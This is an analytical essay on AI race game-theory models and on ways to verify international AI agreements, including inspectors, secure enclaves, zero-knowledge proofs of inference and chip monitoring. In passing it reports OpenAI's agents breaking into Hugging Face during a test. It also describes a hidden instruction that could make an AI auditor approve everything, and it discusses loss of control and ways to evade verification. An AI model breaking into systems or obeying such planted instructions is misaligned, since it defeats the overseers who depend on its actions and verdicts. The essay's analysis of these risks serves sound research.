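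Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore a rough measure of the fear of dominance. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do.

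Suppose µ is 1.5, enmity (e) is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/2e, or 0.75. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it divides that capability by 1 + e, which gives safety levels of 0.6 and 0.45. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 40%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival could reach a score of 0.9 by dropping every precaution. The highest safety level the stronger team can choose without falling behind is 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

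Openness has the opposite effect if the teams are far apart. A team with a capability of 1.4 would run a 30% risk if it knew only its own capability. Once it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, too low to catch up, it can be completely safe and still win.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Halving enmity would therefore let the leader in the first example double its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team could then win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, and it would rather accept its rival's safer victory.

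The formulas also give the average risk of disaster for two teams across all possible capabilities.

| µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but that is hardly an option for companies that test their models every week. A developer that publishes its scores moves the race from the fourth column towards the fifth. That makes almost no difference in the first row and helps slightly in the second. In the last two rows, where skill counts for more than cutting corners, the risks are all lower, but publishing roughly doubles them. This is because even two very strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are public and close, whereas with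 private capabilities only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

### When luck matters too

In that model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states again trade safety for performance, but the better performer is only more likely to win. If it leads by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race.

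A state is tempted to lower its safety only when the race is decisive, meaning m is high. If two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1 to gain speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6, and to 88% when m is 20.

Disclosure has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that recklessness would gain it little and the leader has room to be careful, but states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the second effect is larger if m is above about 6, so secrecy is safer. Below that, openness is safer, except when m is close to zero, where neither state takes any risk and disclosure makes no difference.

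The balance shifts because luck affects behaviour more in open races. When m is high, two states that know they are level each gain a great deal from a small cut in safety. As m falls and chance can overturn a small lead, the same cut gains them very little, so both quickly become more careful. States that don't know their rival's position adjust more slowly. A weak state that suspects it is behind may keep taking risks, and it has a better chance of winning with an unsafe system when the race is less decisive.

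Nobody can measure the decisiveness of the AI race directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what they need to do. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it funded the project heavily. It later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

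The AI race may also be becoming more decisive. If much of the speedup in Anthropic's research now comes from AI, as METR estimated, a small lead could grow into a large one, although distillation helps laggards catch up. A disclosure that was calming in 2023 could therefore be dangerous in 2027, even if it revealed the same gap.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and Washington hurried a delayed satellite programme. One launch failed that December and another succeeded in January. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the missile race, in which the US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and it went on to build more than 1,000. Better information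 might have prevented much of this build-up. But the missile race was mainly about how many missiles each side built, whereas the model is about how carefully states develop a new technology. The other two cases, South Africa's hidden nuclear programme and the treaty against nuclear proliferation, were hardly races.

A large gap may not always make a race safer either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite 2021 work finding that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. Proof of a large American lead might make Beijing more reckless, particularly if it expects Washington to use that lead against it.

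Both race models also initially assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, both states become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own capability, each chooses a safety level 55% as high as when only the winner's precautions matter.

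### Sharing technology in return for restraint

So far, each side has chosen its safety level once, without being able to respond to what the other did. Real governments can make a deal and end it if the other side cheats, so they have a better reason to want information.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race that continues until somebody builds "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. In each round, the leader and the laggard each decide whether to do research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Nobody knows which discovery will be the breakthrough.

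The leader and the laggard can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader shares one older discovery for every new one it makes. The leader is then sure to get the breakthrough first. The laggard keeps receiving useful technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

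Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on the gap between them. If AI's everyday benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If those benefits are larger, it keeps racing however far behind it is, and a deal may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At two discoveries, both sides prefer the deal. At three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If the everyday benefits are larger still, no gap leads to a deal.

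Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in this example, the deal failed at every gap between the rivals because the leader had less to fear from racing. A capability disclosure could likewise help or hurt a deal. If Washington thinks China is two discoveries behind and learns that it is three behind, Washington loses its reason to share.

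The leader could offer money instead of technology, but then the gap would grow. Once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing earlier, and the deal might never take effect. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise.

Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive without perfect monitoring. It can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as accidents are damaging enough, or the breakthrough far enough away, to make cheating unattractive. It can also survive if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. In that case the leader shares something on a fixed schedule, although an unlucky leader may have nothing to share when the date arrives.

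Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained help with civilian nuclear power. Several of the countries that demanded this help were close to being able to build a bomb. But some historians doubt that countries really made the promise in exchange for the help, and some studies found that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and the United States could not offer China anything comparable.

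The deal would also require China, as the laggard, to accept what it fears most, which is that the United States will get the breakthrough first. In the model, enough useful technology can make up for that, but a government that saw American superiority as a threat to its survival would probably refuse. Washington, meanwhile, is trying to widen the gap with chip controls.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a deal in which neither side has to accept defeat. Two firms can either race or slow down to the pace of safety research. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In one example, both firms race if a measure of this danger is below 0.5. Above 1, slowing down is stable and racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the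 other to do.

In the middle range, a firm slows down because it expects that if it cheats, its rival will race. Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and that each firm keeps new models private for six months. A firm that cheated could then gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed, and it would keep that lead even if the rival raced in response. A short enough delay would remove the temptation to cheat, so Fudenberg and Koh see a benefit in evaluators such as METR working inside companies and revealing the companies' progress earlier.

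They model firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, prompt information about a rival's progress could support restraint even when the two are close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues consider openness most dangerous. But it helps only if each side already wants to hold back if the other does. If firms perceive too little danger, they race regardless of what they know about each other's progress.

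### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The sides in a trust dilemma would still race if they expected each other to, but better information about a rival's restraint could stop them.

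They start from two beliefs that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If both are true, they argue, racing could be disastrous even for the winner. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack first. A system strong enough to defeat the world's armies would threaten its owner if it escaped control, and racing to build it would leave little time to make the system safe. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

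They illustrate the choice with these payoffs to one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back if p is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Its main purpose might be to establish some initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the agreement. Less demanding verification would also ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

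The conclusion depends heavily on the table's zero for a state that holds back while its rival races, which is only one point less than the state would get in a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −20, the state would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would also hold back. That value seems closer to the second belief, since a government concerned with survival would dread being at a rival's mercy.

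Another example in the same paper favors racing. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers either outcome a catastrophe, so it races. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same, which would take very good verification. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the example includes only the risk of losing control. If the added risks of war and democratic collapse raised the danger of racing to 40%, the United States would need to be only 60% sure.

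*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this measure leaves out the harm from a disaster, so a government guided only by it would have no reason to stop racing. The paper's stronger argument is that governments may feel the threat of defeat immediately but the threat of losing control only later.

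Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either description can be right. In their model, a state can either pause or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider a loss of control terrible enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they worry much less about it, both race. Between these extremes, the states can face a trust dilemma, or the leader can pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. The United States and China are close enough for this to be a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument.

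In this model, governments' beliefs about the danger matter more than the danger itself. Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is growing, but their evidence comes largely from expert statements and opinion polls, many of them from 2023. They also find that racing becomes more attractive as states grow more certain that superintelligence is possible. An impressive evaluation result could therefore encourage a race, while a frightening incident report could discourage one. The July break-in at Hugging Face made racing less attractive to Amodei.

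### What the models take for granted

Both race models assume that states know how much safety they give up for a given gain in speed. AI developers don't know this, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even those trying to be responsible are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Two governments could see the same test results and still disagree about whether the next step was reckless. Sharing evidence about the danger could therefore do more good than sharing capability scores, because governments might misjudge the danger even if they knew who was ahead.

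The models also assume that information about capabilities is true and that everyone believes it. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give up, but it built more missiles. An AI developer with a narrow lead has a similar reason to exaggerate it, since a rival that thinks it is far behind may stop competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats what states know about each other as given, whereas real states choose what to reveal and spy on one another.

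A government can't infer its rival's intentions from the rival's score, even if the score is true. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a game in which one state may gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty.

The two race models also hold enmity fixed while information changes, but a disclosure can change both. If Anthropic publishes impressive scores and then refuses China access, Beijing may become more hostile as well as better informed. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with µ = 1.5, making capabilities public instead of private changes the risk by less than four percentage points, while halving enmity cuts it by at least 17 points. At µ = 3, the two effects are closer in size. How a government releases information, and what it offers with it, could matter as much as the information.

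Most of these models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that few countries have the computers and talent to compete. But several American companies are racing one another as well as China. With five teams, full enmity and µ at 1.5, the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model is 75% whether capabilities are private or public. Every competitor can also read the same disclosure, so a Chinese laboratory could conclude from a score that it was too far behind to catch up, while OpenAI could learn from the same score that it was only a month behind Anthropic.

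## Showing the verdict and hiding the rest

A developer can let an evaluator examine its secrets in private and then release only the verdict. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked roughly this way, but a rival government that distrusts the evaluator needs some other reason to believe the verdict.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can still leak | Whom the rival must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
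| Human inspectors | Models, records, interviews with staff | A written verdict | Whatever the inspectors remember | The inspectors and whoever chose them |
| Secure enclave | A private model and an agreed test | The agreed result | Whatever the result implies | The maker of the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Private weights and a public claim | A proof that anyone can check | Clues from missing proofs | The mathematics and the software |
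| Hardware monitoring | Network traffic, power readings, declared work | Whether they match | How busy the site is, and when | Whoever built and guards the sensors |

### Inspectors and auditors

Human inspectors are the most flexible of these. They can question an engineer, notice that a test is missing from the records and ask why. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of checks on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. All three have precedents and need relatively little preparation.

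Nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes would work. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of them had a 2% chance of reporting it within a year (an invented figure), a violation known to 50 people would have a 64% chance of being reported in that time, but one known to five people would have only about a 10% chance. An unauthorised training run would involve many engineers, whereas two or three managers could agree to cut a safety test short.

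Inspectors also learn things they leave out of the verdict. An auditor who certifies that a company has finished its tests may notice which experiments excited its researchers most. A government that admits foreign auditors also risks letting in spies, as happened in Iraq.

A company could limit the damage by keeping auditors inside a secure data centre. They could open any file and run any test, but they would leave their phones and notes behind, and only a short checklist agreed in advance would leave the building. An auditor could not take a model's weights, which are too large to memorise, but could still remember a training trick. The company would also control the building and the computers, so it might show the auditors a weaker model than the one it meant to use.

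An AI auditor could do some of this work, and the two sides could erase it afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested an "Evaluations Bot" that would work with sensitive data and output only a non-sensitive result. It estimated that systems of this kind were one to four years off, and warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy. The model would have to resist jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules. For example, a dishonest developer could hide an instruction in its files telling the auditor to approve everything. The two governments would also have to agree on which model to use, even though the best candidates come from the companies under inspection.

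### Secure enclaves

A simpler program could do the checking if both sides trusted the hardware that ran it. A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs an agreed program on private data and releases only the agreed output.

Suppose Washington and Beijing wanted to test whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. They would first agree on a test program and record its fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program. The developer would then send its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the chip would decrypt them only inside its protected memory. After the test, the chip would use a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement giving the result and the fingerprint of the program it ran. The rival could check the signature without seeing the weights. The test questions could also stay hidden from the developer, so that it could not train its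 model on the answers.

Much of the hardware already exists. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that this kind of protection has spread from ordinary processors to AI chips, where Microsoft uses it to hide customers' data from the company running the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which the protection reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once, and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time. Neither reduction would matter much for a test that takes a few hours.

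Trust in the manufacturer is a bigger obstacle. Whoever holds the manufacturer's master keys could sign a false result. Because Nvidia is an American company, an official in Beijing could suspect that the National Security Agency had a copy of its keys, and an American developer would be very unlikely to load its best model onto a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this layer. They want open designs for the security features and a way to scan a finished chip to check that it matches its design. An attacker might also work out secrets from side channels, such as how long the chip takes or how much power it draws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

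Even a perfect enclave releases its output, which may reveal more than either side intended. If the agreed output is a list of which of 1,000 hacking tasks the model completed, the rival gets a detailed profile of the model's abilities. A total score reveals less, and a pass or fail result reveals even less. The two sides therefore need to negotiate the form of the output as carefully as the test itself.

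The developer also has to load the right model. MIRI mentions methods that could catch a developer substituting a weaker model during the test, but a company may also test one model honestly and later serve another. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to establish that a company was serving the model it had evaluated. A safety verdict from March would mean little in June if nobody could tell whether the company had changed the model since.

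### From warheads to language models

Cryptographers can link a test to a particular model without trusting a chip manufacturer by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Nuclear disarmament provides a good example.

Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads, and inspectors want to be sure that each object it hands over is a real warhead. They could compare each object with a warhead they picked at random from a deployed missile, by firing neutrons through both and counting how many come out at each point. But the counts would form an image of the warhead's design.

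In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to make the comparison without producing the image. Before the test, the host country secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring the total to 1,000. If a real warhead would add 300 counts at a certain point, for example, the host loads that detector with 700. When the inspectors see roughly the same total at every point, they learn that the object matches but nothing about its shape.

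The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the new object. A host that had prepared one set for a fake would have a one in two chance of going undetected in a single round, and about one in 1,000 after ten rounds.

This test has two limits that also matter for AI. If the objects don't match, the uneven counts reveal something about how they differ. A match shows only that the new object is like the reference, so the inspectors need some other reason to believe the reference is a real warhead.

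FlashProve is a zero-knowledge system for language models that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a fingerprint: it doesn't reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if they were changed. The developer can then prove, for each reply, that the model with that fingerprint gave that reply to that prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that these proofs could protect consumers from cheap substitutes and help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

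The overhead of proving inference has fallen quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times for FlashProve, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The team used Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token.

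| Step | Cost in FlashProve's tests |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds with 24 processor threads |

A safety test is small enough for this method, though proving every reply from a popular chatbot would take far too much computation. At these speeds, one chip could prove 10,000 test answers of 1,024 tokens each in about 26 hours. The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes, and the rival could check them all in about two days. A larger model would require more computation.

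A rival who uses FlashProve does not have to take Anthropic's word for the result, because the code is public and includes a slow reference verifier written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs) and that the team does not promise that they match. The prover, which handles the secret weights, has not been formally checked. A mistake in it should not let a false claim through, because the verifier would reject the proof, but it could leak the secrets. The developer therefore has more reason to worry about the prover than the rival does.

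Song also points out that FlashProve proves the behaviour of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas companies run their models with rounded decimals. When two possible next words are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and the two versions then give different replies. The company can't prove its reply in these cases, even though it served the reply honestly. Each missing proof gives a small clue about the numbers inside the model, and Song shows that if proofs fail at any rate above zero, someone who sends enough requests can exploit the pattern. FlashProve also leaves the model's general architecture public.

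Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the computation as the company actually ran it and allows for rounding, but this gives a looser guarantee. On its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in each reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and cost about 6.6 times as much. Song's proof for a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 100 times as long to produce as the reply itself. To keep the cost of proving no higher than the cost of serving, a company could prove only 1% of its replies, chosen after it had committed to all of them. A company that cheated on 300 replies would then have about a 95% chance of being caught at least once. That would deter routine cheating but do little to deter a company that needs to cheat only once.

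The zero-knowledge property takes a lot of computation, but a company with secret weights needs it. *Sable* (2026) is a similar system without this property, meant for open-weight models. If such a company used it, the proofs would leak the secret weights after about 20,000 replies.

### Tests that need a human judge

A program can mark a multiple-choice test, so a developer could use these methods to prove its model's score without showing the weights. But judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon takes an expert, and sometimes a laboratory experiment. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that zero-knowledge proofs cannot, in general, cover checks that depend on such outside judgments.

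Their argument uses an artificial puzzle about an enormous table in which every row is a possible secret and every entry is a random 0 or 1. Anyone can look up an entry by asking an outside source, but there are far too many rows to search. A developer claims to know a row that contains only zeros. Unless the rival looks up that row, the developer could make up the zeros without anything in their conversation exposing the lie. But looking up the row tells the rival the secret.

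Chiesa and colleagues compare this to a company that wants to prove its new drug passed a laboratory test, but without revealing the molecule. A partner would need a sample to repeat the test, and the sample would reveal the structure. More computing time does not help, and neither does debate, a proposed method of AI oversight in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

The theorem rules out only a method that works for every such claim, so private proofs may still be possible for some. It also assumes that the outside source gives unsigned answers. Chiesa and colleagues show that if the source digitally signs each answer, a zero-knowledge proof is possible for any check of this kind, with reasonable overhead.

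For an AI safety test, a panel of weapons experts could read the model's answers, judge how dangerous each one was and sign their judgments. The developer could then prove to the rival that enough judgments were favourable for the model to pass, without revealing the answers or the model's weights. But the experts would see the answers, and the rival would have to trust them to judge honestly and guard their signing keys. A government that chose cryptography because it distrusted the other side's inspectors would still have to agree on a panel of inspectors, although the panel would need much less access than an auditor inside the company.

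### Watching the chips

The methods so far check models that the developer has chosen to submit, but a rival may worry more about a model the developer hasn't disclosed. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into two parts. The first is making sure that known data centres do only the work their owners declare, which governments could check by attaching equipment to the chips. The second is making sure that there are no secret data centres, which has to be done with satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

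*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that governments could add quickly to existing data centres, and *A System Overview* avoids any need for a chip that both sides trust. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, works in these steps:

1. The developer isolates its AI computers, so that everything going in or out passes through a device that the rival controls.
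2. The device records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic. The rival can't read the traffic, and the developer can't later change its account of what was sent.
3. From time to time, the rival picks an output at random and challenges the developer to explain it.
4. The developer's declared program runs again on the recorded inputs, somewhere that keeps them confidential.
5. The rival learns how well the declared program predicts the output.

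For the fourth step, the developer could rerun the program on its own computers inside an enclosure that the rival controls, or the rival could do the same in one that the developer controls. A zero-knowledge proof could replace either arrangement once it takes little enough computation.

This design tries to make secret work useless by leaving no room to get the results out, rather than by seeing everything that happens on the chips. If each token in the output is one of 100,000 possibilities, it could carry about 17 bits of hidden information. If rerunning the declared program narrows the possibilities to two, the token can carry at most one bit. A site that produced 10 million tokens a second could still smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in about nine days. If the rerun predicted the tokens so well that only a hundredth of a bit was left in each, smuggling it out would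 take two and a half years.

The design therefore depends on reproducing a model's output almost exactly, which is hard when chips round numbers slightly differently. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six workshop papers describes a demonstration that exact reproduction is possible. The full system exists only as a plan for a prototype.

Power meters would be easier to install because they stay outside the computers. The rival would work out how much electricity the declared work should use and look for a surplus. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work could still escape notice. If the rival has only the meter and the developer's declared number format, the paper's measure of hidden work is at most 1.16. That limit falls to 0.059, about a twentieth as much, if the rival can also rerun the declared work on its own machines and rule out several ways of disguising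 hidden work. No verifier can do all this today. A rival's test machines would also differ from the developer's in their chips, firmware and cooling, all of which affect how much power a calculation takes.

Baker and colleagues think developers could probably get around all the technical layers until research advances substantially. The unsolved problems include building network taps that both sides accept, making server cases that show signs of tampering, and spotting data designed to fool a partial rerun. A system that combined several imperfect sensors might be useful earlier, but its users would have to know how large a violation it could miss.

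### Which model, how much computing, and whether it is safe

The claim closest to being provable is that a particular model gave a particular reply. FlashProve has done this for one large open-weight model. Claims about the amount of computing are harder to prove, because a proof that a reply came from certain weights does not show how much work the computer did. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which someone fills much of a supposedly large model with zeros or other simple patterns that take almost no computing. A developer can give good evidence for the work it declares but can't yet prove that it did no other work.

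Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, even with better cryptography. A proof can show that a model scored 98% on an agreed test, but not that the test covers the ways the model might fail. MIRI thinks that the science of evaluations is at an early stage and that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules. Even if inspectors could establish that a model used less than a certain amount of computing or scored below a danger limit, somebody would still have to show that the limit was set at the right level.

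*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts to agree on them. There is also no reference for a safe AI model like the reference object used in the 2014 warhead test.

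A verdict about conduct could still be useful to a rival. An enclave or an inspector could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised on the model it later released, and did not change the pass mark afterwards. That would ease the rival's worry that the company was careless, but not its worry that even careful developers don't understand what they are building.

### How much one bit can reveal

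Even a yes-or-no verdict can reveal a developer's strength. Suppose inspectors announce only whether a new model has crossed a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. As in the earlier examples, the rival starts with a 30% belief that the developer has a strong lead. It thinks that 70% of developers with a strong lead would have a model over the threshold, compared with 20% of those with a modest one. If the inspectors say yes, its belief in a strong lead doubles to 60%. If they say no, it falls to about 14%. The rival learns this about the lead from the verdict itself, even if the enclave or proof works perfectly and keeps every weight secret.

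A certificate for strict safeguards has the same effect if only models over the threshold need one. From its date, a rival could also infer roughly when the developer crossed the threshold.

Inspectors could hide whether a model is over the threshold by issuing the same certificate if it is below the threshold or if its safeguards meet the strict standard. The rival would learn that the model was not both dangerous and badly guarded, which is most of the reassurance that someone who fears catastrophe wants, but would not learn which condition the model met. If half the models over the threshold were well guarded, a certificate would lower the rival's belief in a strong lead from 30% to about 24%.

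A failing verdict would reveal much more than a passing one, because only a model that was both dangerous and badly guarded could fail. A developer that expected to fail would be tempted to withdraw before the verdict, but the rival would notice that too. A withdrawal would resemble a missing proof in FlashProve, except that the rival would not need to collect thousands of examples.

### Daley's feedback loop

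These leaks grow when verdicts arrive month after month. Daley examines this problem with a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computing before it starts. Laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators would keep records that would reveal any tampering. A jointly run technical body would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would warn each country of the other's planned training runs without limiting what either could build.

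Daley's main requirement for such a system is filterability. The equipment and the rules of the institution that runs it must both filter out irrelevant secrets; a promise that inspectors will ignore them is not enough. The inspected country must be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. The designers should also state what kind of adversary they have in mind and test how much it could learn.

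Those tests have to cover reports in combination. A single statement that a site kept to its limits reveals very little. But a rival could combine two years of such statements with power use, satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and movements of equipment to estimate when a laboratory would finish its next model. Records of when chips were out of action could show how reliable a country's computers would be in an emergency. The inspected country can filter what it reports officially, but it can't control what the other side's intelligence agencies already know.

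Better monitoring can therefore make a government less willing to grant access. A government that fears what a rival could infer hands over less data, which leaves the rival less sure that the government is complying. The rival improves its software to compensate, but the same software can extract more secrets from whatever data it gets. The government then assumes the worst about what the rival can learn and offers even less, while the rival asks for more.

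Suppose inspectors with full records could detect 60% of undeclared training runs, and better software would raise this to 80%. If the inspected government responded to the new software by withholding so many records that detection fell to 50%, inspectors would detect fewer runs than they did with the old software.

Domestic politics can speed up the loop, and Daley cites an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, critics pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. This was true, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the explosion might leave. Opponents assumed that muffling the explosion would be easy, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it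 would be and what a cheater would risk. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise describe every conceivable evasion and demand closer inspections, which would bring back the fear of espionage.

As training methods improve, a run below the threshold may produce a model that the threshold was meant to cover. Companies can also make a model more capable without a new training run by using more computation to answer each question. And if inspectors discover an undeclared run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and agreed penalties that start small.

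Besides filterability, Daley wants both sides to test possible evasions against scenarios agreed in advance, with independent replication and published margins of error. A panel that both sides trust could examine the sensitive material and release only its conclusions and their uncertainty. Anyone who wanted a stricter standard would then have to point to tested evidence. Daley thinks these measures would only slow the loop.

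How much filtering is possible remains unclear. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but does not regard it as evidence that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. The scanner at the Soviet missile factory is the strongest historical evidence against a runaway loop, but it only had to distinguish between two types of missile.

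### The more hopeful case

Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, Harack and coauthors examined how countries could verify each of several possible agreements. They made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that their conclusions would not depend on everything going well.

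Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are also hopeful about the long run. They found a plausible way to deal with every practical problem they identified, including many ways of cheating. Their confidence comes largely from redundancy. If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, less than 2% would get past all six. The three that rely on people would miss about 12% on their own.

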